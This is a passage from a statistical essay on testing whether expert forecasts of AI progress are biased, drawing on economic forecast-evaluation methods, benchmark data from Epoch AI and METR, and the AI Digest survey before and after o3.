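Correcting for the bias did not reliably improve the forecasts. Seong and Lee added the average past error for the current state to each new forecast. In 2016–19, this reduced the typical error by 22% for forecasts two quarters ahead and made little difference one or three quarters ahead. From 2020 to early 2024, it increased the typical error by 27% to 38% at every horizon from zero to three quarters. A correction based on the Mincer–Zarnowitz line consistently failed, as Webb's had for American inflation forecasts.

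### Regimes defined after the outcome

These results depend on the method of assigning periods to regimes. If an analyst uses the outcomes to assign them, even a perfect forecaster will look biased.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the same gain every year, and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Afterwards, an analyst calls the half of the years with the largest gains "fast" and the other half "slow". The fast years are simply the years with positive errors, and the mean of the positive half of a normal distribution is

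σ·√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

The mean error is therefore about +0.8 standard deviations in fast years and −0.8 in slow ones. If σ is 10 points and there are ten years of each kind, the mean errors are typically +8 and −8 points, with standard errors of about 1.9. Each t-statistic is around 4, and the analyst will almost always reject the hypothesis of no bias, even though nothing is wrong with the forecasts.

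A milder version of the mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the analyst splits the years at the median of some other variable, which is normally distributed and has a correlation of ρ with the forecast errors. The false averages are then ±0.80ρσ, or +4 and −4 points if ρ is 0.5. With ten years in each regime, the t-statistics would be about 1.4, so the averages would often be taken for noise. The false finding would look more convincing with more data, since fifty years in each regime would give t-statistics of about 3.

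To avoid this, the analyst must define regimes by what forecasters could have known when they made the forecast. For example, the analyst could group forecasts by whether the record on a benchmark had risen by more than 20 points in the year before the survey opened, or by whether a company had already released a model trained with the new method. For forecasts made the summer before GPT-4 came out, "the year in which GPT-4 came out" is not a valid regime, and neither is a faster trend that researchers could measure only from later data.

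Seong and Lee mostly follow this rule, but they define the regime by inflation over the whole quarter in which the bank made the forecast. In February, when the bank forecasts inflation for January to June, it has no figures for March. An unexpected price rise in March makes the quarter more likely to count as above target and also makes the forecast error more positive. Because that quarter is half of the period being forecast, some of the bias at one quarter ahead could be an artefact. The forecasts three quarters ahead are less exposed because they cover the following half-year. Using the last quarter with published figures would remove the problem at both horizons.

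### Do recession dates have this problem?

The NBER uses output, employment and other data to decide that a recession has started, usually months after the event. A quarter therefore counts as part of a recession partly because growth turned out to be low. Seong and Lee likewise object to official Korean recession dates because the Bank of Korea could not have known them when it made its forecasts.

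A simple example produces errors like the Federal Reserve's without any inefficiency. Suppose growth is 3.5% in expansions and −1.5% in recessions, and there is always a 15% chance that the next quarter will be a recession. The best forecast is

0.85 × 3.5 + 0.15 × (−1.5) = 2.75%.

The error is +0.75 in every expansion and −4.25 in every recession, a gap of five points. Over many quarters the errors average zero, and no available information could have reduced them. Both errors disappear once the quarter has begun and the staff can see which state the economy is in.

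So the large recession effect shows that the staff could not tell a quarter ahead whether there would be a recession. Recession dates fixed afterwards are suitable for testing this, which is the question in the title of the paper by Sinclair and colleagues, but not for showing that the staff ignored information. Sinclair and colleagues leave open whether they did, and note that in most economic theories recessions result from unpredictable shocks.

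An analyst could test efficiency by replacing *D* with a variable the staff already knew, such as whether their own estimate for the current quarter showed falling output. Recessions usually last several quarters, so the first quarter of a recession may surprise the staff, but the third need not. If the staff still overestimated next quarter's growth after recognising a recession, their errors would be predictable and their forecasts inefficient.

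The periods of rising inflation need the same change. They run from the lowest point of an inflation cycle to the highest, and nobody can be sure inflation has reached its lowest point until it has started to rise.

### When the boundary between regimes is unknown

Analysts often suspect that the bias changed but don't know when. They can calculate the Wald statistic for equal bias before and after each possible break date and keep the largest. They usually leave out the first and last 15% of dates so that neither period is too short.

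The largest of many statistics is bigger than a typical one even when nothing has changed, so the usual threshold of 3.84 is too low. It would indicate a break in roughly a third of long series that have none. The econometrician Donald Andrews derived suitable thresholds in 1993. For a change in one average, with 15% left out at each end, the 5% threshold is about 8.7.

Take these invented average errors from twelve annual surveys, in points:

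1, −3, 2, −5, 0, −1, 3, 6, −1, 5, 4, 1.

The largest Wald statistic, about 7.1, comes from splitting the series in the middle. The average error is −1 in the first six years and +3 in the last six. The p-value is about 2% if the analyst chose that date in advance, say because companies switched to a new training method then. An analyst who found the date by searching has to use the higher threshold and can't reject equal bias. Even the higher threshold is approximate with only twelve errors, because Andrews derived it for large samples.

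This method works best if the bias changes once and stays changed. A bias that comes and goes may never produce a large difference between the forecasts before a given date and those after it. Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan proposed rolling tests in 2016 for less stable conditions. The analyst tests unbiasedness or efficiency in a window of, say, 20 consecutive forecasts, moves the window forward by one forecast and repeats the test. The largest statistic from all the windows again needs its own critical values, which depend on the window's length relative to the whole series.

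Rolling tests are good at detecting a bias that lasts for several years, but they can miss one that appears only under certain conditions. For example, forecasters might underestimate progress in every year that follows a breakthrough and overestimate it by about as much in other years. If breakthroughs come every second year, the errors in any long window will average about zero.

Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, group forecasts by an observed variable rather than by date. For AI forecasts, this variable could be *s*, the rise in a benchmark record during the year before the forecast. An analyst may suspect that the bias depends on whether *s* is high, but not know what counts as high.

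1. Choose a possible threshold γ and fit e = μ + θ·(1 if s ≥ γ, otherwise 0) + u. The mean error is μ below the threshold and μ + θ above it.
2. Calculate the Wald statistic for μ = θ = 0, which means no bias on either side.
3. Repeat this for every threshold between, for example, the 15th and 85th percentiles of *s*, and keep the largest statistic.
4. Simulate how large that maximum would be by chance. The computer multiplies each observation's contribution to the regression by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, recalculates the maximum, and does this many times. Reject the hypothesis if the real maximum is above 95% of the simulated ones.

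To test efficiency, the analyst replaces *e* with the error multiplied by the forecast. In other versions, the bias changes gradually around the threshold, or appears whenever *s* is far from its normal level in either direction. The method excludes the lowest and highest values of *s* as possible thresholds, not the first and last dates, so it can also detect a change near the end of the series.

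Odendahl and colleagues used their test to compare forecasts of US stock returns from 1966 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates was no better than a simple average, but it was better when economic growth was low. Tests that averaged over all periods and tests with rolling windows both missed this difference. The study of the European Central Bank that Seong and Lee cite used the same method, because the bank had aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%" without naming an exact figure, and it estimated the threshold at 1.8%.

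The method requires an observed variable *s*, so it does not cover models in which the economy switches between hidden states. In simulations, it still worked when *s* measured the true state imprecisely. For an efficiency test of AI forecasts, forecasters must also have known *s* when they made their forecasts. Searching over thresholds is safe because the simulated critical values account for the search, but these values don't correct for an *s* that contains the outcome.

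Indicator saturation requires even fewer assumptions about when the bias changes. Neil Ericsson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, has used it on US government forecasts of the federal debt. The method gives every forecast date its own dummy variable, which is 1 on that date and 0 on all others. A regression can't estimate as many coefficients as there are errors, so in the simplest version the analyst includes dummies for half of the dates and records the significant ones, then does the same for the other half. A final regression includes all the recorded dummies, and those that are still significant mark the dates with unusual errors. With 100 dates and a 1% significance level, about one dummy should remain significant by chance. Other versions use dummies that stay at 1 from a given date onwards, which detect lasting changes better.

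A significant dummy shows that an error was unusual, but not that anyone could have foreseen it. In Ericsson's data, the large errors mostly occurred around turning points in the business cycle, which forecasters may have had no way to predict.

| Method | What the analyst chooses | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Wald statistic over break dates | The shortest period allowed on each side | A long series in time order, preferably with one lasting change |
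| Rolling tests | The length of the window | A long, regular series, with many forecasts in each window |
| Threshold test | The variable that defines the state | That variable at every forecast date, with many forecasts on both sides of the threshold |
| Indicator saturation | The significance level | A series long enough for half of the dates to show what a normal error is |

No set of AI forecasts yet comes close to meeting these requirements. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers only a few times, and AI Digest's survey has results for one year. LEAP's monthly questions may eventually provide a long enough series, but its forecasts with horizons of a year or more will overlap heavily.

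### Forecasts before and after o3

AI Digest's survey allows one comparison between periods whose boundary is already known. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened and a month before it closed. The company reported that o3 could solve about 24% of FrontierMath, against a previous record of 2%. According to Binksmith and colleagues, that was already higher than the median forecast that respondents had made for the end of 2025.

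The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. The first figure must be in percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would be 28%, which is above o3's score. If both figures are in percentage points, the medians were roughly 10% and 50%. The group sizes come from Eli Lifland's account of the survey's ranking, and not everyone in the ranking answered the FrontierMath question.

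| Forecasts made | People in the ranking | Median forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 138 | About 10% | About +30 |
| After o3 | 275 | About 50% | About −10 |
| Whole survey | 413 | 40% | +0.7 |

The survey's most accurate benchmark forecast therefore combined forecasts from one group that were much too low with forecasts from another that were somewhat too high. Its accuracy depended on how many people happened to answer before 20 December. If the survey had closed on 19 December, FrontierMath would have been its largest benchmark error, ahead of Cybench.

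In May 2025, seven months before the deadline, Binksmith and colleagues published separate forecasts for the two groups on every question. So nobody could have used the results to pick a boundary that made the errors look different.

But people who answered in early December could not have known that they were forecasting "before o3", whereas everyone who answered in January could have known that o3 existed. In December, an efficient forecaster might have seen a 20% chance of a breakthrough that would raise the score to 50% by the end of the year, and otherwise expected 5%. The mean of that forecast is 14% and the median is 5%. If the breakthrough then happens, both are far too low, even though the forecaster was right to treat it as unlikely. Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December, and the main exception to her optimism about benchmarks was FrontierMath, which was less than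 two months old when o3 set the new record.

The two errors also come from a single outcome. The difference between them is

(y − 10) − (y − 50) = 40 points

whatever the result *y* turns out to be. An analyst who tested for equal bias by treating the respondents as independent would reject it easily, but only because the two groups gave different forecasts. They should have given different forecasts, because one group had more information. The result affects only where the pair of errors lies. If the best score had been 25%, the errors would have been +15 and −25, and the later group would have looked like the worse forecasters.

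Epoch AI thinks the later group reacted slightly too strongly to o3. Its reviewer made a similar mistake in May 2025, writing that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. One reason to doubt Epoch AI's explanation is that the starting and final scores came from different tests. OpenAI measured the starting 24%, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%, and Epoch AI's own best score for o3 was 18.7%. If respondents had started from 18.7% and expected the same gain, their median forecast would have been about 45%, and the error roughly half as large.

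The groups also contained different people, so some of the 40-point difference may be due to who was in each group. The date of an answer also doesn't reliably show what the respondent knew. The organisers updated the scores shown on the survey form several weeks after it opened, and some respondents were apparently still using the old record of 55% for SWE-bench Verified.

Across all questions, the later respondents did better. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers' colleagues, came eighth among the 138 people who forecast before o3 was announced but 41st overall. So only eight of the top 41 had answered before the announcement, although early respondents made up a third of the ranking. An analyst would expect this if o3 was useful news, and it doesn't show whether either group was biased.

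Adding the other benchmarks would not solve the problem of having one outcome, because their results all come from the same year and o3 affected expectations for several of them. To estimate how forecasters' bias changes after a major announcement, an analyst would need many announcements, each with its own later result. Surveys could collect this data by asking the same people again after every major release and keeping their earlier answers.

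## What one-sided errors after a change in training methods show

OpenAI's o3 was a reasoning model, a new kind of AI system that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting a task right. If the new method made AI progress faster, forecasters who still expected the old pace would have underestimated progress year after year.

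A change in the pace of AI progress does not necessarily mean that the forecasters' bias has changed. Suppose a capability index rises by 8 points a year until some date and by 15 points a year afterwards.

| Forecast gain before and after | Mean error before | Mean error after | Did the bias change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, then 15 | 0 | 0 | No, there was never any |
| 8, then 8 | 0 | +7 | Yes, it appeared |
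| 15, then 15 | −7 | 0 | Yes, it disappeared |
| 1, then 8 | +7 | +7 | No, it was there all along |

Progress sped up by the same amount in every row, so evidence of faster progress says nothing by itself about the forecasters.

### Evidence that progress sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. A model with capability C has an expected score of

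1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because hard benchmarks take over as easy ones reach their ceiling, the index can follow progress for much longer than a single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, proposed using it to detect rapid accelerations.

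Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to those 17 points, required the lines to meet, and tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024, rising 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 per year after it.

The break date is much less certain than it looks. When Epoch AI resampled its dataset at random many times, 90% of the resulting break dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two lines fit the data better than one on both of the standard scores that penalise extra parameters, AIC (43.6 against 48.8, lower being better) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). But Epoch AI counted the break date as a single parameter, even though it had searched thousands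 of dates for the best one. Counting it as two would shrink the BIC advantage from 3.4 to about 0.6. Epoch AI also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, though it notes elsewhere that real accelerations might be more continuous.

METR's time horizons also show a speed-up, which Epoch AI estimates at 40%, starting in October 2024. A simple calculation from the horizons Epoch AI lists shows that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on which models mark the start and end of each period.

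| Period | Models at each end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to October 2024 | GPT-2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | About 6 months |
| March 2023 to October 2024 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | About 8 months |
| October 2024 to November 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About 5 months |
| October 2024 to November 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version), Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 months |

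The models that end the last two rows came out five days apart. Progress sped up by about a fifth or roughly doubled, depending on the choice of rows.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026, with a larger set of tasks, its *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Because these periods overlap, the doubling times before and after the start of 2024 differ by more than these figures show. In March METR corrected a mistake that had raised some recent horizons by up to about a quarter, or a third of a doubling, which is too little to explain the speed-up.

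The newest readings of the two measures differ in quality. Epoch AI finds that the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, reaching 162.5 in June 2026. METR has almost run out of tasks for its series. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and the August 2026 version lists no new measurement after 8 May. A further speed-up may have begun inside the companies. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but added that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

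### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But other curves that bend upwards did well on individual measures, and the idea of drawing separate lines came with hindsight.

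The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in reinforcement learning. One would expect this pattern if the new training caused the acceleration, because the three faster measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a speed-up.

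The timing fits less well. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of the break and just outside its 90% interval. The method may explain the gap, because Epoch AI's two lines have to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. In September 2024, o1-mini scored about four points above the trend for non-reasoning models. If a line rising 14 points a year is four points above a line rising 6 points a year in September, the two cross six months earlier, in March.

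Something may also have changed before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's top score for a non-reasoning model rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, but by 11 points in the following year. Some of that difference may be noise, since GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of about nine points. Epoch AI cautions that companies began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and longer written reasoning within the same few months. The data can't separate the effects of these three changes or rule out a shared cause, such as more spending.

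### From repeated errors to bias

The case against the experts can be set out in four steps.

1. AI progress became faster in 2024.
2. Experts then underestimated it repeatedly.
3. Unbiased forecasters would not keep making errors in the same direction.
4. Therefore the experts are biased.

The evidence for step 1 is good in programming and mathematics but much thinner elsewhere. Step 2 has less support than people tend to assume. Of the surveys considered here, only AI Digest's opened after the break and has a full set of results, and its respondents overestimated the result on one of the five benchmarks. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated all four AI results, but they made their forecasts before the break, and one unexpected development may explain all four errors.

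Even if step 2 is true, step 3 is false as a statement about any particular run of years, because two kinds of unbiased forecaster can produce one-sided errors.

### Forecasters who learn gradually

If the doubling time of METR's horizon falls from seven months to four, growth rises from 12/7 ≈ 1.71 doublings a year to 12/4 = 3. The difference is 1.29 doublings. A forecaster who starts from the old rate and closes 30% of the gap every year makes these errors:

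| Year after the break | Forecast growth (doublings) | Actual growth | Error | Actual horizon growth as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 3 | +1.29 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 3 | +0.90 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 3 | +0.63 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 3 | +0.44 | 1.4 |

The errors shrink but never change sign. Switching to three doublings after the first year would have been more accurate, but at the time, that one fast year might have been a fluke. If growth had gone back to 1.71 doublings, the forecaster's errors after the first year would have been −0.39, −0.27 and −0.19, while a forecaster who had switched completely would have had an error of −1.29 in the second year.

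How fast to learn depends on how often surprises last. Suppose the true growth rate changes every year by a random amount with variance *q*, and measured growth differs from the true rate by temporary noise with variance *r*. If both are normally distributed, the best forecaster eventually closes a constant share *K* of each error, where

K²/(1 − K) = q/r.

For K = 0.3, q/r is 0.13. Learning at 30% a year is optimal if, for example, the standard deviation is one doubling for the noise and 0.36 doublings for the lasting changes. This forecaster's errors are unpredictable on average over all the histories that could have happened, even though they all point the same way in a history with one large, lasting change.

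*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) cites economists who have made similar arguments. Andolfatto and colleagues argued that when regimes rarely change, rational people learning about a new one make errors that seem predictable in small samples. Farmer and colleagues showed that a rational forecaster with strong prior beliefs about long-run trends may take a very long time to unlearn them.

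Slow learning can still be a fault when noise is low. With noise of one doubling, the forecaster's typical error is 1.2 doublings, so a first-year error of 1.29 is not unusual. If the noise is only 0.3 doublings, the same error is 3.6 times the typical one. A good forecaster would then conclude that something larger than the usual small changes had happened and learn much faster than 30% a year. METR's measurements are noisy enough that people can reasonably disagree about whether slow learning is a fault. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1.8 to 20 hours, or about 3.5 doublings, although some of that uncertainty affects all models alike and matters less for growth.

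LEAP's experts may be learning slowly. Their spring 2026 forecast that the record at 80% reliability would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies 1.2 doublings in about eight months, almost exactly METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months. Doubling every four months would raise the record to about 6 hours. However, an expert could know about the speed-up and still expect it to fade, for example because reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of computing budgets indefinitely.

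### Forecasters who allow for a rare jump

The other kind of forecaster doesn't need to learn anything. Suppose there is a 10% chance every year that a new method adds 30 points to a benchmark score, and the forecaster knows this. The mean forecast then includes 0.10 × 30 = 3 extra points. In ordinary years it is 3 points too high, and in a year with a jump it is 27 points too low. The errors average zero in the long run:

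0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 27 = 0.

Forecasts that allow for a rare event look biased in a sample where the event never happens or happens more often than its probability implies. Economists call this a peso problem, after the Mexican peso, because investors in the early 1970s already expected it to lose value, years before the 1976 devaluation. The average error over a five-year record can therefore be misleading.

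| Jumps in five years | Probability | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | −3 |
| 1 | 33% | +3 |
| 2 | 7% | +9 |
| 3 or more | 1% | +15 or higher |

No five-year record gives the correct answer, which is zero bias. A critic would most likely accuse this forecaster of hype, but after one jump would accuse them of underestimating AI. Critics are also more likely to check forecasts after a dramatic year, so accusations of underestimating AI are more common than the table implies.

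A median forecast would barely reflect the jump, so its errors would be about 0 in ordinary years and +30 in a jump year. The forecast would sometimes look far too low, but it would never look like hype.

A single jump in the level of a score can explain one bad year, or many bad forecasts that share a deadline, but not a long run of underestimates. For a rare event to explain a long run, it has to be a lasting increase in the speed of progress. A forecaster who gave such a change a 10% chance would underestimate progress when it came, and would keep doing so while working out whether the change was permanent. This kind of pattern may appear even when forecasters know which regime they are in, since Hajdini and Kurmann, also cited by Eva and Winkler, show that rational forecasters' errors can then seem predictable in small samples.

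### Could the errors have been predicted at the time?

The claim that forecasters are unbiased would be impossible to refute if any run of errors could be excused as learning or bad luck. Eva and Winkler, economists at the US Federal Reserve, offer a stricter test. Anyone who calls forecasters biased has to show that a correction based only on past data would have improved the forecasts.

1. Set aside an initial training period, and estimate the bias from the forecast errors already known at the end of it.
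2. Use the estimate to correct the next forecast.
3. When another result arrives, estimate the bias again and correct the following forecast.
4. Add up the squared errors of the original forecasts and of the corrected ones, and compare the totals.

If an analyst adds the average past error to each of the gradual learner's forecasts from the second year to the fifth, the total squared error falls by 42%. But if the first surprise is temporary, the correction changes the second-year error from −0.39 to −1.67. Over many surprises of both kinds, corrections reduce the error on average if the forecaster learns too slowly, but no correction helps if the forecaster learns at the right speed.

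The peso problem is harder to detect. After several quiet years, the analyst subtracts 3 points from each forecast. This removes the error until the next jump, when the error is 30 points instead of 27. The correction lowers the squared error by 9 in each quiet year but raises it by 171 in the jump year, so it takes 19 quiet years to make up for one jump, and jumps come every ten years on average. An analyst whose data end before the jump will wrongly conclude that the forecaster was biased.

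Eva and Winkler applied the test to professional forecasts of US economic variables, some going back to 1968. They used the first 40 quarters for training. The table shows how much two corrections changed the total squared error of average forecasts made three quarters ahead.

| Forecast of | Correcting for the mean error | Correcting with a Mincer–Zarnowitz line |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in national output | +4% | +15% |
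| Consumer price inflation | +7% | +4% |
| Unemployment | +3% | +4% |
| Federal Reserve's main interest rate | −6% | +1% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | −30% | −5% |

For most economic variables, the corrections made the forecasts worse, as they had in the smaller studies by Webb and by Seong and Lee. One popular correction assumes that forecasters revise their forecasts too little, so it pushes every revision further in the same direction. When the pandemic began in 2020, forecasters lowered their growth forecasts, and the correction lowered them further. The economy then recovered faster than the original forecasts had implied.

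Interest rates were the main exception. They fell for decades while forecasters kept predicting rates that were too high, and a simple correction would have helped for most of that time. This is the closest economic parallel to experts who keep underestimating AI progress. It also shows the limit of the test, because the quarterly errors all come from one long decline. A rational forecaster who learns slowly, like the one Farmer and colleagues describe, could have made the same errors.

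Household inflation forecasts show that correcting for past one-sided errors can make forecasts worse. From about 1990, Americans' average expectation for inflation stayed above actual inflation for two decades, and correcting for the gap worked well. But in 2021 inflation rose far above what households expected, and the correction made the errors larger. A peso problem would look like this, although the survey doesn't show whether households had allowed for such a burst of inflation.

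Even if a simple correction fails the test, a better one might have predicted the errors. Eva and Winkler concede that the test can miss a real, stable bias that a test using the whole sample would find. They also cite Bianchi and colleagues, who used machine learning to improve on professional forecasts of output and inflation with only the data available at the time.

Whether one-sided errors in AI forecasts show bias depends on what forecasters could have known at the time. People who answered AI Digest's survey in December 2024 could not consult Epoch AI's index, which did not yet exist, or METR's trend, which came out in March 2025. At that point, METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its data far better than a continually accelerating curve, though it noted that progress might recently have sped up. By 2026 the speed-up was public knowledge, so underestimates from then on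 would be harder to defend as unforeseeable.

### Error patterns that change

A correction works only if the pattern of errors lasts. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, tested this with 24 professional forecasters of US inflation between 1969 and 2014. (REH is the rational expectations hypothesis, the economists' name for the theory that people forecast efficiently.) For each person, they fitted

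e = a + b × (latest revision) + u.

A positive *b* means the forecaster revised too little, and a negative *b* means the forecaster revised too much. If everyone had a fixed tendency to underreact or overreact, *a* and *b* would stay the same over time. Frydman and Stillwagon argue that they would also stay the same if rational forecasters faced an economy that switches between recurring regimes with fixed probabilities. Instead, the coefficients had structural breaks. This result held for forecasts three quarters ahead and, in a later version of their paper, for forecasts one quarter ahead.

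The post *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, by Frydman's later co-author Tabor, shows how large the changes were when the same regression was run on the professionals' forecasts from 1970 to 2021.

| Period | Slope *b* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| 1980–2019 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 2020–2021 | Positive and significant, from eight quarters | |

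When Frydman and Tabor estimated the break dates from the data, they found a significantly positive slope only from spring 1972 to early 1974, yet a regression on the whole sample makes underreaction look permanent. An analyst in 1980 might have concluded that forecasters should roughly double every revision, but over the next forty years that advice would mostly have added noise to their forecasts.

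Frydman and his co-authors conclude that forecasters face changes to which nobody can attach probabilities in advance, so rational people can make systematic errors whose form changes over time. Their theory goes further than the peso problem, in which the forecaster knows the odds of a jump. It may suit AI better, because it is hard to say what probability an expert in 2022 should have given to reasoning models. But the theory rules out very little, because almost any sequence of errors is compatible with unforeseeable change, including the errors of a careless forecaster who makes a different kind of mistake each decade.

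## When forecasts and errors are correlated

An expert who believes that AI systems will score 73% on a benchmark next year may answer in a hurry, round the number or adjust it to please an employer. The analyst sees only the reported figure. A Mincer–Zarnowitz regression on such figures can have a slope well below 1 even if the experts' beliefs are sound.

### What endogeneity means in this regression

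Suppose the analyst wants to learn the line y = α + βf + u. Least squares divides the covariance of forecasts and outcomes (a measure of how closely they move together) by the variance of the forecasts. In a large sample the result is

β + cov(f, u)/var(f).

The forecast is endogenous if cov(f, u) is not zero. The estimated slope is then wrong, and more data won't fix it.

The analyst can't detect a correlation between forecasts and errors by looking at the residuals, because the least-squares line always makes them uncorrelated with the forecast *f*. Forecasts are endogenous only relative to some other line, such as the one that relates outcomes to what the expert really believed. Anyone who calls forecasts endogenous therefore has to say which line they want to estimate.

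If α = 0 and β = 1, then *u* is the forecast error, y − f. An efficient forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, so the Mincer–Zarnowitz test is meant to detect a correlation between them. But the correlation alone doesn't show whether it was caused by the expert's poor judgement or by something else that happened between the judgement and the data.

### Noise in the reported forecast

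Many professional economists start from a statistical model's forecast and then adjust it by hand. *Testing bias in professional forecasts* (Franses, 2021) treats the adjustment as a measurement error. The same algebra applies if an AI expert reports the forecast f = m + a, where *m* is the expert's belief and *a* is noise from rounding, haste or an arbitrary adjustment. Assume that the noise averages zero and is unrelated to both the belief and the outcome *y*. If the line relating outcomes to beliefs is y = α + βm + ε, the slope for reported forecasts follows in four steps.

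1. Replace *m* with f − a, which gives y = α + βf + (ε − βa).
2. The noise is now in both the forecast and the error term, with opposite signs if β is positive. Their covariance is −βσₐ², where σₐ² is the variance of the noise.
3. The variance of the reported forecasts is σₘ² + σₐ², where σₘ² is the variance of the beliefs.
4. The estimated slope is therefore β − βσₐ²/(σₘ² + σₐ²), which simplifies to

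β / (1 + σₐ²/σₘ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage towards zero "attenuation". Suppose an expert's beliefs about different benchmarks have a standard deviation of 20 points and are right on average at every level, so β = 1. Noise in the forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 points lowers the slope to 1/(1 + 100/400) = 0.8. If the forecasts average 50, the intercept rises to 10 and the mean error stays at zero. With enough data, the joint test will reject these forecasts, even though the beliefs behind them were unbiased and efficient.

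Rounding to the nearest ten points would lower the slope much less, only to 0.98, because it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. The same noise has a far larger effect when the forecasts are close together. AI Digest's four median forecasts had a standard deviation of about 20 points for the final scores but under 5 points for the gains. If both included noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, a true slope of 1 would become 0.98 for the scores and about 0.6 for the gains.

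Most personal noise cancels out in the median of more than 300 answers. Noise of 10 points per person would move such a median by less than a point. Only errors that respondents share can noticeably distort the published forecasts, such as the outdated Cybench record that they all saw on the survey form.

Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, estimated that personal noise makes up 10% to 30% of the average squared error in professional forecasters' predictions of US inflation, about as much as bias does. They followed the same people over many surveys. They treated movements that forecasters had in common as reactions to news or to a shared mood, even if some people reacted more strongly than others, and counted whatever remained in one person's forecasts as noise.

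This method doesn't require known outcomes, so it could work for AI milestones that have not happened. But it needs the same people to answer the same question many times, because noise and disagreement look the same in a single survey. AI Impacts' surveys don't meet that condition, and LEAP would have to repeat its questions more often.

Noise also interferes with tests based on revisions. If a forecaster accidentally reports a number 5 points too high, the latest revision is 5 points too large and the error (outcome minus forecast) is 5 points too low, so the forecaster appears to have overreacted to news. Rounded probabilities can also make forecasters look more certain than they are. After correcting for rounding, Glas and Hartmann (2022) found more uncertainty among professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment.

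### Private information

In February 2026 OpenAI was reported to have fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), 13 new accounts had also bet more than $309,000 in the hours before the company unveiled its web browser, though nobody has publicly shown who owned them.

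An insider's forecast may look endogenous, since the secret affects both the forecast and the outcome. But private information causes no problem if the forecaster uses it well. Let the outcome be

y = s₁ + s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are independent and average zero. A laboratory employee knows s₁, perhaps from tests of an unreleased model, and nobody yet knows s₂. The employee's best forecast is f₁ = s₁, and the error is s₂. The slope is

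cov(s₁, s₁ + s₂)/var(s₁) = var(s₁)/var(s₁) = 1.

The forecast already includes the private information, so that information can't also be in the error. An outsider who knew s₂ but not s₁ would also have a slope of 1. A tournament participant who knew GPT-4's MMLU result months early would have had an advantage over the others, but this difference in information would not have made either that participant or the others fail an efficiency test.

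Private information becomes a problem only with a further assumption, such as that the analyst tests an average of the forecasts. In the earlier example of two efficient forecasters with different news, that average had a slope of 2. Bonham and Cohen (2001), in *To Aggregate, Pool, or Neither*, call it well known that private information makes tests on consensus forecasts unreliable even if every forecaster is rational. Crowe, in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, found this effect in growth forecasts for many countries. The study found that the consensus gave too much weight to old public information, that irrational individuals were not the cause, and that a simple adjustment cut forecast errors by 5%.

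Forecasters may also trust their private information too much. Suppose the employee knows s₁ only through an unreliable internal test, x = s₁ + n, where the noise *n* has the same variance as s₁. The best forecast is half of *x*. An employee who reports 0.8x has a slope of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. This time bad judgement causes the low slope, and an analyst who adjusted the slope upward would hide a real fault in the forecasts.

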